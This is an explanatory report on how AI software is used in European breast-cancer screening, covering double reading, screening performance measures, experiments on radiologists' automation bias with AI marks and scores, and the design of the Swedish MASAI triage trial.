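# How the place of AI in breast screening changes what radiologists examine, recall and answer for

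## How two radiologists read a mammogram, and where AI can enter

Breast screening is the regular X-ray examination of women who have no symptoms, to find cancers while they are still small and easier to treat. In most European countries, a public programme invites every woman in a certain age band, commonly 50 to 69, every two or three years, and a radiographer takes X-ray images of both breasts, called mammograms. European programmes usually have two radiologists read every examination. About 99 in 100 of the women who attend do not have breast cancer, so the radiologists are looking for a few cancers among mostly healthy breasts. Some programmes now also use artificial intelligence (AI) software that has learned from large collections of earlier mammograms to estimate how suspicious an image is and to mark the suspicious spot. A programme can use that estimate at several points in the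 work, and the choice affects what information the radiologist has when she makes her decision.

### From image to letter

A standard examination consists of two images of each breast, one from above (the craniocaudal view) and one from the side at an angle (the mediolateral oblique view). The first reader views them on a monitor, compares them with any earlier mammograms, and records a judgement. In Norway, the reader scores each breast from 1 (no sign of cancer) to 5 (high suspicion), according to Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. Scottish readers choose among four options, according to de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*: return to routine screening, a repeat because of poor image quality, a review because the woman reported symptoms, or a review because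 the images show a possible cancer. A reader who finds something suspicious flags the examination, but the flag does not yet mean that the woman will be recalled.

A second reader then assesses the same images, either without seeing the first reader's decision (a blinded read) or with access to it (an unblinded read). Readers work independently in Norway, as do the Danish readers described in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2023). In the Skåne region of southern Sweden, the second reader routinely sees the first assessment. England uses both methods. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) examined the records of 1.1 million English women and found that the second reader was blinded for 34% of them.

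Seeing the first reader's opinion can change the second reader's decision. Cooper and colleagues estimated that, at a woman's first screen, second readers agreed with the first reader's flag 74.7% of the time when they could see it and 69.8% when they could not. When the first reader had called the examination normal, second readers flagged about 2.3% either way. Many centres send only disagreements to further review, so a flag that the second reader merely copies can become a recall that nobody has questioned. Centres with blinded reading recalled slightly fewer women (3.96% against 4.16%), but their first readers, who had no earlier opinion to see, also flagged less often, so part of the gap must come from other differences between the centres. De Vries and colleagues found that second readers agreed more often with a first reader who had more years of practice than they did, though the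 study's records did not show which readers had looked at the first opinion.

After the two reads, programmes reach a joint decision in more varied ways than their shared vocabulary suggests. In Norway, a score of 2 or higher from either reader sends the examination to a consensus meeting of two or three radiologists; 7.2% of examinations went there in 2024. German programmes have a similar rule, and their meetings include both readers and at least one head radiologist (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). In southern Denmark, only disagreements go further, to a single experienced radiologist who sees both opinions and decides alone. This is called arbitration, and the arbitrator may have been the second reader of the same examination. Of the 46 English centres in the trial that supplied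 Cooper's data, 13 used a third reader and 33 used a group. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, compared two London centres. The centre that reviewed only disagreements reviewed 3.9% of examinations, while the centre that reviewed every examination flagged by either reader reviewed 11.3%.

If the suspicion remains after this step, the programme recalls the woman for more X-ray views, ultrasound and sometimes magnetic resonance imaging, followed by a biopsy if there is still doubt. The other women receive a letter with a normal result. In England, the NHS's *Breast screening pathway requirements* state that the programme must send results to the woman and her general practitioner within two weeks of screening. They also require each reader to enter their own report, as the person directly responsible for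 it.

### Counting the outcomes in 10,000 women

Suppose 10,000 women attend one round of screening, and 60 of them have a breast cancer that is found at screening or diagnosed later, before the next invitation. The readers recall 300 women, of whom 50 have cancer and 250 do not. The other 9,700 women get a normal result, but 10 of them have cancer. All the usual measures of screening performance can be calculated from these figures.

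| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | Share of screened women called back for further tests | 300 of 10,000 | 3% |
| Cancer detection rate | Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women screened | 50 in 10,000 | 5 per 1,000 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) of recall | Share of recalled women who turn out to have breast cancer | 50 of 300 | 17% |
| Interval cancers | Cancers diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one | 10 in 10,000 | 1 per 1,000 |
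| Sensitivity | Share of the cancers present that screening finds | 50 of 60 | 83% |
| Specificity | Share of women without cancer who get a normal result | 9,690 of 9,940 | 97.5% |

Real programmes vary around this example. Elhakim and colleagues' counts for southern Denmark come to about 79 cancers, 59 of them found, and 266 recalls per 10,000 examinations. Norway's 2024 rates come to about 63 cancers found and 320 recalls per 10,000.

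Because cancer is so rare among the women screened, specificity barely moves even when the readers' behaviour changes considerably. If they recalled another 100 healthy women in the example, specificity would fall by one percentage point, to 96.5%, but the recall rate would rise by a third, to 4%, and the PPV would drop to 12.5%. Recall rate and PPV therefore show changes in radiologists' behaviour more clearly than specificity does.

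Sensitivity is also difficult to measure because missed cancers have to appear before anyone can calculate it. The result depends on how long women are followed and which cancers count as missed. Warren and colleagues followed women for 39 months and included cancers found at the next screening round, three years later, among those missed. By that standard, two human readers with arbitration had a sensitivity of 48%. The Danish figure, with two years of follow-up and without the next round's cancers, is 73.9%.

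Interval cancers take just as long to count, but they matter most for the women concerned. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues point out in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that these cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. In 20% to 30% of cases, a second look at the previous mammogram shows highly suspicious signs. A higher detection rate is harder to interpret by itself, because some of the additional cancers may be slow-growing and would never have harmed the woman (overdiagnosis).

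### Why programmes pay for a second reader

In the United States, a single radiologist normally reads a screening mammogram. European programmes use two because one reader misses cancers that another sees. In southern Denmark, the first reader alone would have found 63.7% of the cancers, while both readers and the arbitrator together found 73.9%, with the same recall rate of 2.7%. In the south of the Netherlands, according to *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a second reader raised cancer detection from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000, but recall also rose, from 3.0% to 3.6%. Arbitration probably explains part of this difference, since it removes many of the second reader's extra flags before they become recalls.

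In the broadest summary of the evidence, the review behind the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019), adding a second reader was associated with a rise in cancers found from 460 to 497 per 100,000 mammograms and a fall in interval cancers from 220 to 172. The results on false alarms are less clear. One calculation gives about 10 fewer per 1,000 women with double reading, another gives about 4 more, and both ranges of uncertainty include no difference. Most of the underlying studies date from the time of film mammography. The expert panel recommended double reading only conditionally and split ten to nine on whether the benefit was small or moderate. It noted that the second reader adds most where readers have little experience, and that double reading increases recalls and false alarms where both readers read 5,000 or more mammograms a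 year. Cooper and colleagues mention earlier English work in which the cancers that only the second reader caught were smaller and less aggressive, which may mean earlier treatment or overdiagnosis.

Hovda and colleagues estimated how much time double reading takes in Norway, where 95 radiologists at 16 centres read about 247,000 examinations in 2024. The median read took 25 seconds and the mean 41, excluding reads of more than ten minutes as probable interruptions. To be safe, they assumed a full minute per read. On that assumption, double reading takes 6.5 years of full-time work, or 9% of the radiologists' working time at the centres. The share ranges from 5% at a large centre to 21% at one with only two positions. Consensus meetings add an estimated 2.9 years, and the examination of recalled women about 6.2.

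If software replaced one of the two readers for every examination, Norway would save about 3.3 years of radiologists' time. If the recall rate also rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the additional assessments would take 4.6 years, more than the time saved. Hovda and colleagues allow an hour of a radiologist's time for each recalled woman, which is as long as sixty reads take.

Even so, programmes have good reason to want to reduce the time radiologists spend reading. The radiologists who read screening mammograms also examine women with symptoms, and they are scarce. The EU-REST survey, reported in *Current status of radiologist staffing, education and training*, found between 51 and 270 radiologists per million inhabitants across the EU's member states, and 45% of Europe's radiologists were over 51 in 2022. The United Kingdom lacks 32% of the consultant radiologists it needs, according to the Royal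 College of Radiologists' 2025 census, which HealthManagement reported in *UK radiology workforce gap widens*. These figures cover all radiologists, so the shortage in breast imaging may be better or worse. Demand is also growing, because guidelines now recommend screening for women in their late forties and early seventies. One response, in the United Kingdom, has been to have specially trained radiographers read mammograms too. NHS guidance, *Breast screening*, lets two of them read the same examination, although an arbitrator who decides alone must be of consultant level. The Danish Health Authority has gone further and recommended that AI replace the first reader, if it proves efficient.

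Norwegian readers now average about 5,200 reads a year each. If AI took over half the reads, the same 95 people would do about 2,600 each, below the 3,500 to 11,000 a year the Commission's panel suggests for keeping a reader in practice. The panel had very little evidence for that range, but a programme that introduces AI will have to choose between fewer readers and less practised ones.

### Where AI can enter

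An AI system for mammography produces a risk score for the whole examination and AI marks on suspicious spots in the images. Screening programmes can use these outputs at five points in the reading process.

- During the read (a concurrent aid): the radiologist sees the score, the marks or both while she is still forming her judgement.
- Before the read (triage): the radiologist sees a worklist that the software has sorted by risk, and the score determines whether a colleague will read the examination as well.
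- After the read (a safety net): the radiologist sees nothing from the software unless she calls normal an examination that it rates as highly suspicious, in which case a warning appears and shows her where to look again.
- Instead of a reader (a replacement reader): the one remaining radiologist sees only the mammogram, and the software's flag comes up at the consensus meeting.
- As an extra reader: both radiologists see what they have always seen, and the consensus meeting also receives examinations that only the software has flagged.

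Some of the large European studies combine these positions. MASAI, the Swedish randomised trial reported by Lång and colleagues, uses AI for triage, but its readers also see the risk score and, for the riskier examinations, AI marks after a first look without them. PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, combines a safety net with a "normal" label that the radiologist can see in the worklist before opening the images. Only ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of AI as a replacement reader, comes close to testing a single position. A difference in recall between two of these studies may therefore come from any of the ways they use AI, or from the screening programmes themselves.

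Official advice differs on where AI should enter the reading. As of July 2026, the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* favour AI as a support for two readers and advise against a single reader with AI support. The panel rates the certainty of the evidence as very low in both cases. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI*, ten Italian scientific societies want AI to sort mammograms into those for one reader and those for two.

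### Three meanings of engagement

People who ask whether AI makes radiologists more or less engaged may mean any of three things. The first is reading effort, meaning which examinations a radiologist reads and for how long, which researchers measure in reads and seconds. The second is readiness to flag, meaning how much suspicion a reader needs before she flags an examination, and how easily she changes her mind when she sees another opinion. The English second readers who agreed more often with a visible flag differed in their readiness to flag, though they read just as many mammograms. The third is uptake, the share of the software's findings that radiologists act on, either by changing their own assessment or by recalling the woman after a consensus meeting.

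Reading effort, readiness to flag and uptake of the AI's output can each change without the others. An AI that replaces one of the two readers halves the reading effort and shows the remaining radiologist nothing that could sway her, so uptake depends almost entirely on the consensus meeting. A concurrent aid may leave the number of reads unchanged and still shift the radiologist's readiness to flag on every examination. With a safety net, uptake is easy to count because the radiologist must accept or reject each warning, but the warnings concern only a small part of her work. Reading time alone cannot show whether a radiologist who spends less time on an examination labelled "normal" is using her attention sensibly or has stopped looking properly.

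## AI scores and marks shown during the read

Most of the experiments on concurrent aids, which show the radiologist their output while she is still deciding, used one of two commercial systems, Lunit's Insight MMG or ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara. Both give each suspicious region a score up to 100 and rate the whole examination by its highest region score. Both mark only the regions that reach a cut-off, and the cut-offs differ. Insight MMG marked every region that scored 10 or more in the two experiments below that used it, while one version of Transpara marked nothing below 43.

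A radiologist can respond to AI scores and marks in three ways. A mark may draw her eyes to a spot she would have passed over, or lead her to spend less time on the rest of the breast. She may treat a score as a second opinion and agree with it, whether or not she has seen anything new in the image. The scores may also change how often she expects to find cancer, and so how faint a sign she will act on. A single score can prompt all three responses at once. To tell them apart, researchers have used eye trackers, deliberately wrong suggestions, and reading lists with far more cancers than any screening unit sees.

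### How much suspicion is enough

A radiologist has to decide how much suspicion of cancer is enough to flag an examination. Gommers (2026), in the Radboud University doctoral thesis *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, explains this choice with signal detection theory, a framework from psychology. Mammograms of women with cancer generally look more suspicious than those of women without, but the two groups overlap. Wherever the radiologist draws her line, some cancers will fall below it and some healthy breasts above it. Lowering the line catches more cancers but causes more false alarms, and raising it reduces both.

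The best place for the line depends on how common cancer is and on how bad each kind of mistake would be. The theory expresses the strength of the evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a given appearance occurs in women with cancer than in women without. A reader who wants to keep the total cost of her mistakes as low as possible should flag an examination when

likelihood ratio > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

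where p is the prevalence, the share of women in the list who have cancer. The rule follows from the odds. Before the reader looks, the odds that a woman has cancer are p to 1 − p. What she sees multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, and flagging becomes the cheaper choice once the result exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss.

In the earlier example, 60 of 10,000 women had cancer, so p is 0.6% and (1 − p)/p is about 166. In a list where half the women have cancer, (1 − p)/p is 1. If the harms of a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall stay the same, a reader of the second list should act on evidence about 166 times weaker.

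If a missed cancer is as bad as 20 false alarms, a finding needs a likelihood ratio above 8.3 to be worth flagging in ordinary screening, but only above 0.05 in the list where half the women have cancer. A slight asymmetry that is twice as common in women with cancer as in women without it means a 1.2% chance of cancer in ordinary screening, which is too low to flag. In the half-cancer list, it means a 67% chance. Even a finding ten times more common in healthy women than in women with cancer would leave a 9% chance of cancer in that list, which is still high enough to flag.

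The consequences of errors matter as much as the prevalence of cancer. American radiologists recall about 10% of the women they screen and Dutch radiologists 2.3%. Gommers attributes part of that gap to American worries about the legal consequences of missing a cancer. Under the rule, more serious consequences for a miss mean a lower threshold for recall.

Radiologists don't calculate this while they read, and human readers follow the rule only loosely, but they do respond to prevalence. As the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe and Karla Evans, whom Gommers quotes, put it, "If you don't find it often, you often don't find it." Readers also seem to adjust during a long batch of mammograms. Recalls and false alarms decline while cancer detection stays roughly level, although the findings on detection are mixed. Possible explanations are that readers become more reluctant to flag after seeing many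 normal examinations, that they tire, or that their visual perception changes.

### A list in which half the women have cancer

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) gave radiologists a list of this kind. They used mammograms from Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden, taken between 2010 and 2013, and randomly selected 379 women who were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years and 379 who stayed healthy. The hospital's records showed what the original screening radiologists had decided about each woman.

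Three breast radiologists then repeated the screening procedure on the 758 examinations. Two of them shared the first read, the third did a blinded second read, and two of the three discussed every examination that either reader had flagged. Nobody told them what proportion had cancer. Six weeks later they repeated the procedure on the same examinations, with Insight MMG's marks and scores on the screen during both the reads and the discussion. The software counted a score of 40 or more as positive, a cut-off chosen in an earlier study to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening.

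| | Original screening | Study readers without AI | Study readers with AI | AI alone (no discussion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations flagged | 34% | 59% | 46% | 36% |
| Women recalled | 31% | 57% | 44% | – |
| Sensitivity | 61% | 81% | 75% | 69% |
| Specificity | 98% | 67% | 86% | 96% |
| PPV of recall | 97% | 71% | 84% | – |

Without AI, the study's radiologists recalled 307 of the 379 women with cancer, 75 more than the original readers had. They also recalled 124 of the 379 healthy women, where the original readers had recalled six. At that rate, a programme screening 10,000 women would recall about 3,250 healthy ones. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised how many cancers the list contained and unintentionally lowered their threshold for recall. A lower threshold fits the rule, although following the rule would have meant recalling nearly everyone.

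The experiment differed from the original screening in more than prevalence. Different radiologists read the mammograms, without earlier mammograms or biopsy history, whereas the original readers knew the women's biopsy history and any symptoms they had reported. A false alarm in an experiment also doesn't lead to a woman being recalled, and that alone could lower a reader's threshold for recall.

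A reader who only lowers her line for flagging a mammogram finds more cancers and raises more false alarms, but she can tell women with cancer from women without it as well as before. Signal detection theory measures that ability as the distance between the two groups' average levels of suspicion, in standard deviations. If both groups form bell curves of equal width, as the simplest version of the theory assumes, the table's figures give a distance of about 2.4 for the original readers, 1.3 for the study's readers without AI and 1.8 for the same readers with it. Curves of unequal width would give other numbers. Still, the study's radiologists probably flagged more freely than the original readers and were also worse at telling the two groups apart, as one would expect of readers who lacked the earlier images.

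When the radiologists saw the AI's scores and marks, their sensitivity and specificity both moved towards the software's. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, against 69% for the software alone, and specificity rose from 67% to 86%, against 96%. They recalled 71 fewer healthy women but found 23 fewer cancers, missing 39 they had caught without AI and catching 16 they had missed. The drop was larger for small tumours. With AI, they recalled 119 women with invasive cancers of up to 15 millimetres, down from 134, and 128 women with larger ones, also down from 134.

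Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two effects that people call automation bias. In the first, readers drift towards the software's balance between misses and false alarms, making one kind of mistake less often and the other more often. In the second, readers trust wrong suggestions and make more mistakes of both kinds. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues argue that the drift might be useful because it would make radiologists more alike and give women a more equal chance of recall. If they are right about the drift, whoever sets the software's cut-off also partly sets the radiologists' threshold. A programme that lowers the cut-off to find more cancers should then expect its readers to recall more women, even where they disagree with the software.

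### The suspicions that readers gave up

After seeing the AI information, the radiologists who shared the first read withdrew 66 of their 321 flags (21%) and the second reader withdrew 102 of 251 (41%). Together they changed only six normal readings into flags. These readers had been flagging far too much for ordinary screening, so the software gave them more reasons to withdraw a flag than to add one. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether the second reader was the more or the less experienced, so the difference in withdrawal rates cannot be attributed to experience.

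The radiologists changed their decisions much less often when they had strongly suspected cancer. They rated each examination from 1 (no lesion) to 5 (definitely malignant). The first readers changed their decision on 30% of the examinations they had rated 3, and the second reader on 48%. For examinations rated 4, the shares were 3% and 10%, and the radiologists almost never changed their decision on a 5. They withdrew about a quarter of their flags where they had seen a single suspicious sign. Where they had seen three or more, the first readers withdrew only 6% and the second reader 2%.

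How often radiologists gave up a suspicion also depended on the kind of sign. They gave up suspicions of architectural distortion, a pulled pattern in the tissue without a visible mass, in 29% and 17% of cases. The figures were 23% and 19% for asymmetry, which is dense tissue in one breast without a counterpart in the other, and 16% and 13% for masses. They gave up only 8% of their suspicions about calcifications, which are tiny bright deposits of calcium.

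Al-Bazzaz and colleagues write that wrong changes of mind were more common with subtle signs, but their counts are less clear. After seeing the AI information, readers dismissed 34 asymmetries, four of them in women with cancer, and 17 groups of calcifications, twelve of them in women with cancer. Readers deferred to the software most easily on signs for which it was usually right. They rarely deferred to it on calcifications, and were mostly wrong when they did. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the signs that are difficult for the software differ from those that are difficult for radiologists.

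Of the 168 withdrawn flags, 111 concerned healthy women and 57 concerned women with cancer. Half the women on this list had cancer, so the one-third share of wrong withdrawals would not carry over to ordinary screening, where nearly every withdrawn flag would concern a healthy woman. The programme would look more efficient, even if its readers were dismissing the same share of the cancers they had spotted.

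The radiologists were also faster with AI. The average time for double-reading an examination fell from 21 to 13 seconds, a reduction of 38%. They timed themselves with a stopwatch from the moment the images appeared to the decision, leaving out the time spent describing the findings. In an earlier experiment that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues cite, reading time rose from 63 to 72 seconds with AI. Part of the 38% reduction may come from the order of the sessions, because the reading with AI always came second, when the radiologists had already seen every image once and were more used to the task. The fixed order could also have affected their accuracy, since by the second session they may have had a better idea of how many cancers to expect.

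### Where radiologists look

Researchers use eye trackers to study what radiologists do during a read, which reading times alone do not show. The trackers record where the eyes pause (fixations) and for how long. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked twelve Dutch screening radiologists from ten institutions, with between 4 and 32 years of experience, as they read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The radiologists read the examinations first without AI and then, at least 52 days later, with Transpara. Transpara showed a risk category for the whole examination as soon as the reader opened the images, but showed its marks and their scores only when the reader clicked a button.

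The readers gave each examination a suspicion score, from which the researchers calculated the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen examination with cancer as more suspicious than one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The readers' average AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97 with AI. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but both changes could have been due to chance. The software alone reached an AUC of 0.99 on these examinations, so it almost always rated an examination with cancer as more suspicious than one without.

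Average reading time barely changed (29.4 seconds without AI, 30.8 with it), but the radiologists distributed it differently. With AI, they spent 20 seconds instead of 25 on examinations that Transpara rated as low risk, and 47 instead of 37 on those it rated as medium to high. They looked at less of the breast (9.5% of its area instead of 11.1%) and spent longer on regions that contained cancer (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4), but they did not reach those regions any sooner. Gommers and colleagues think the readers began with their usual search and turned to the marked spots only after switching on the marks. The recordings support this, since readers covered 7.5% of the breast before doing so and 4.7% afterwards.

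They interpret the narrower search as more efficient, and note that experienced radiologists also look at less of the image than beginners and perform better. But the software does not draw attention to cancers it leaves unmarked. The experiment could hardly test how a narrower search affects the detection of those cancers, because Transpara rated none of the cancers in the experiment as low risk.

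Gommers's thesis breaks down the missed cancers by how long the reader looked at the tumour. Twelve readers each read 75 examinations with cancer, making 900 readings. Without AI, they missed the cancer in 165 of these. By the published percentages, the reader never looked at the tumour in about 21 of the misses, looked at it for no more than a second in about 50, and looked longer but decided against recall in about 94. With AI there were 115 misses, roughly 10, 24 and 81 of each kind. Misses where the reader had overlooked or barely glanced at the tumour fell by about half, and those where the reader had examined and dismissed it fell by about a seventh. Most of the benefit therefore came from redirected attention, although the change in the mix of errors could be due to chance.

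With AI, recalls rose for some women and fell for others. Four of the twelve radiologists recalled a 67-year-old woman with cancer when they read without AI, and nine did when the screen showed a "very high risk" rating. Eight recalled a 50-year-old woman with cancer without AI, but only four did with AI, which rated her cancer as intermediate. Among healthy women, a low rating cut the recalls of one from seven to two, and a medium-high rating raised the recalls of another from six to ten.

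These results have some of the same limitations as those of Al-Bazzaz and colleagues. The readers knew that the set contained more cancers than usual, they had no earlier mammograms, and the session with AI always came second. However, Gommers and colleagues cite other experiments that varied the order of the sessions and found a similar gain in accuracy.

### When the software is wrong

To see whether a radiologist is using AI as evidence or simply following it, researchers have to look at cases where the AI is wrong. Good software is rarely wrong, so Dratsch, Chen and colleagues made up the AI's suggestions for their study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and classify each on the BI-RADS scale, the standard American scale for reporting mammograms, on which 1 means negative and 5 means highly suggestive of cancer. The radiologists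 believed that an AI system had proposed a category for each examination. The first ten proposals were all correct, but twelve of the remaining forty were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists gave the right category less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were more easily led to choose a more suspicious category than the images justified. They scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

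These figures are the best-known evidence for automation bias in mammography, but they are probably better evidence that it exists than of how large it is. All the radiologists read with suggestions, so the experiment does not show how they would have classified the twelve misleading examinations on their own. An error on the BI-RADS scale is also not always a wrong recall, since a radiologist who calls a benign finding normal has chosen the wrong category but made no difference to the woman. In addition, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong. In the list that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used, the software missed 31% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 4% of the healthy women. If it did the same among 10,000 women with 60 cancers, about 410 of its verdicts would be wrong, or 4%, and fewer than 20 of those would be missed cancers. Radiologists who see a wrong suggestion every third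 or fourth time might come to distrust the system, while those who almost never see one might trust it more than the experiment's subjects did. The experiment does not show which of these happens in practice.

When experimenters invent AI errors, they also choose which images the errors appear on. Real software makes its mistakes on particular kinds of image, which may or may not be the ones radiologists find difficult. For reasons like this, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, and concludes that existing studies do not establish how large or lasting the harm from reliance on AI is.

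Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023) that his group next wanted to use eye tracking to understand how radiologists reach decisions with AI. A University of Nottingham group has since done this with a real system, Insight MMG. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the English screening programme read 60 examinations without AI and, six weeks later, with it. The group chose the examinations so that the software was wrong about nearly half, with 14 missed cancers and 14 false alarms.

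For cancers that the software failed to flag, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their eyes paused slightly less often with AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. That difference is too small to explain the drop, so the readers may have looked at much the same things and judged them differently. But an average over the whole image could hide it if they only glanced at the tumour.

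The readers' specificity on these healthy women rose from 21% to 39% with the software, even though it had wrongly marked their images. An example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade report on the published version of the study, suggests why. The software had placed three marks on a normal mammogram, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked a suspicious region when they read it without the software, but only two did when they could see its marks. The readers apparently took a low score as a sign that the spot was probably harmless. The effect of a mark thus depends on its score, and a programme that displays marks with scores of 10 and above will also be showing readers many marks that reassure them.

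However, marks take time: readers needed a median of 25 seconds for examinations without marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. The Nottingham researchers conclude that, because readers can dismiss false alarms, manufacturers should concentrate on reducing missed cancers, but without adding marks. These aims conflict because the simplest way to miss fewer cancers is to lower the cut-off, which produces more marks.

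Gommers ran a further experiment on whether the timing of the information can protect the reader. Nine Dutch radiologists read 150 examinations, half with cancer, under three conditions: without AI, with a category shown at once and the marks on request, and with everything shown from the start. She deliberately included many cancers that Transpara had scored below 43 and healthy women it had scored at 43 or above. Where the software was right, the AUC rose from 0.90 without AI to 0.97 with it. Where it was wrong, the AUC fell from 0.38 to 0.23 when the marks came on request and to 0.21 when they appeared immediately. The difference between the two displays could be due to chance. All nine radiologists wanted AI support, and seven preferred to call up the marks themselves.

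An AUC of 0.38 is worse than guessing, so even without AI the radiologists tended to rate these healthy women as more suspicious than these women with cancer. The software made mistakes mostly on images that also mislead people. An AI aid cannot correct a radiologist when it makes the same mistake she does, and it may make her more certain of that mistake.

The experiment is relevant to MASAI, where radiologists first looked at the images without marks. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) warn in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* that AI can worsen anchoring, the tendency to hold on to an initial piece of information. A first look without AI is meant to let the radiologist anchor on her own impression. Gommers's on-request display withheld only the marks, so readers still saw the AI's category when the images opened, before they had formed a view. An experiment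 that also withheld the category would better test whether a first look protects the reader.

Some readers say they defer to the software. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists gave reasons for changing their assessments after seeing the AI output. When they changed the category, they cited an overlooked finding about as often as greater trust in the AI than in their own judgement. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. The software can help a trainee by pointing her to a finding she missed. But if she becomes more confident without seeing anything new, she adds no judgement of her own, and her second opinion is worth little to a programme that pays for two.

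### From the laboratory to the screening room

All these experiments used lists in which cancer was common, which limits how far their results apply to routine reading. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that the change in prevalence would be small in practice. If AI removed half the examinations from an American radiologist's list, he said, the share of women with cancer among the rest would rise from 0.4% to 0.8%. By the threshold rule, this would halve the likelihood ratio that justifies a flag, compared with a 166-fold fall in the list where half the women had cancer. Wolfe wants to know whether readers behave as if prevalence had risen much further than it has, since their expectations depend on their beliefs about the software as well as on the cancers they find.

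Radiologists have the longest everyday experience of marks from computer-aided detection, which reached them in the 1990s. Early studies suggested that one reader with such a system might replace two. As Gommers recounts, large studies of clinical practice then found more recalls, false alarms and biopsies, but no increase in cancers detected. The old systems marked so much normal tissue that radiologists lost time and stopped trusting them. Current systems make far fewer false marks, and several prospective studies in screening programmes have reported higher cancer detection with AI support, mostly without more recalls. But MASAI and PRAIM each combined several uses of AI, so neither can show how much the on-screen information contributed.

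The experiments suggest a risk that would be hard to notice in routine work. A Norwegian radiologist who reads 5,200 examinations a year, close to the national average, sees about 31 women with cancer. If the software misses 31% of cancers, as it did at the cut-off Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used, it will miss about ten of these, or one in every 500 examinations, and she will not know which. A biopsy will show her when she was right to overrule the software, but if she wrongly accepts its assessment, the cancer may be found a year or two later, in a clinic that has no reason to connect it with the software. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues therefore recommend that programmes monitor each radiologist's results as well as the overall figures.

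Having two readers is a safeguard only if they make different mistakes. When both see the same AI marks and scores, they receive the same wrong suggestions. In the experiment of Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, two radiologists read every examination and a discussion followed every flag. With AI, this process still missed 39 cancers that it caught without AI.

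## Sorting examinations to one reader or two

Under triage, one radiologist reads most examinations, and two read those that the software rates as most suspicious. The largest test of triage is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), which enrolled almost 106,000 women in southern Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Lång and colleagues, who ran the trial, let the software influence the radiologists because they wanted "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They reasoned that radiologists should raise fewer false alarms when they know the software has given an examination a low score, and miss fewer cancers when they know the score is high.

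### The trial step by step

The trial screened women at four sites, in Malmö, Lund, Landskrona and Trelleborg. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for screening every 18 to 24 months, and the trial also included women screened every year because of an earlier breast cancer or a moderate hereditary risk. The invitation explained the trial, and 172 of 106,106 women opted out.

After a radiographer took the usual images, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned the examination to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. The radiologists knew which group the woman was in, but she and the radiographer did not, so the assignment could not affect the images.

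In the AI group, Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The scale divides a screening population into ten groups of roughly equal size, so about one examination in ten should score 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The second reader could see the first reader's assessment, as is routine in Skåne. The archive kept separate worklists for single and double reading, and it showed the score in the worklist and on the monitor with the images. Radiologists therefore knew the score before they looked at the images.

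The software marked images only in the 30% or so of examinations that scored 8, 9 or 10. Readers first went through the images without the marks, then switched them on at the end. Lång and colleagues restricted the marks because they feared that more of them would disturb the reading and cause false alarms. For examinations that scored 1 to 7, the software gave readers only the score.

The worklist also flagged the 1% of examinations with the highest risk as "10H". The trial team told readers to recall these women unless the software's finding was an obvious false positive. This made recall the default, whereas a radiologist normally needs a reason to recall a woman.

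Sixteen radiologists read the examinations. Before each session they rolled a die to decide whether they would read the ordinary examinations (1 to 3) or the AI group's (4 to 6). This stopped them from choosing the list they preferred and spread the stronger and weaker readers over both groups. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, which excluded one of the sixteen. The rule would matter more in a unit with many trainees. Beginners in the AI group would read only examinations that scored 10, and would get little practice with ordinary normal mammograms. Lång and colleagues expect that programmes will have to revise their requirements for single reading.

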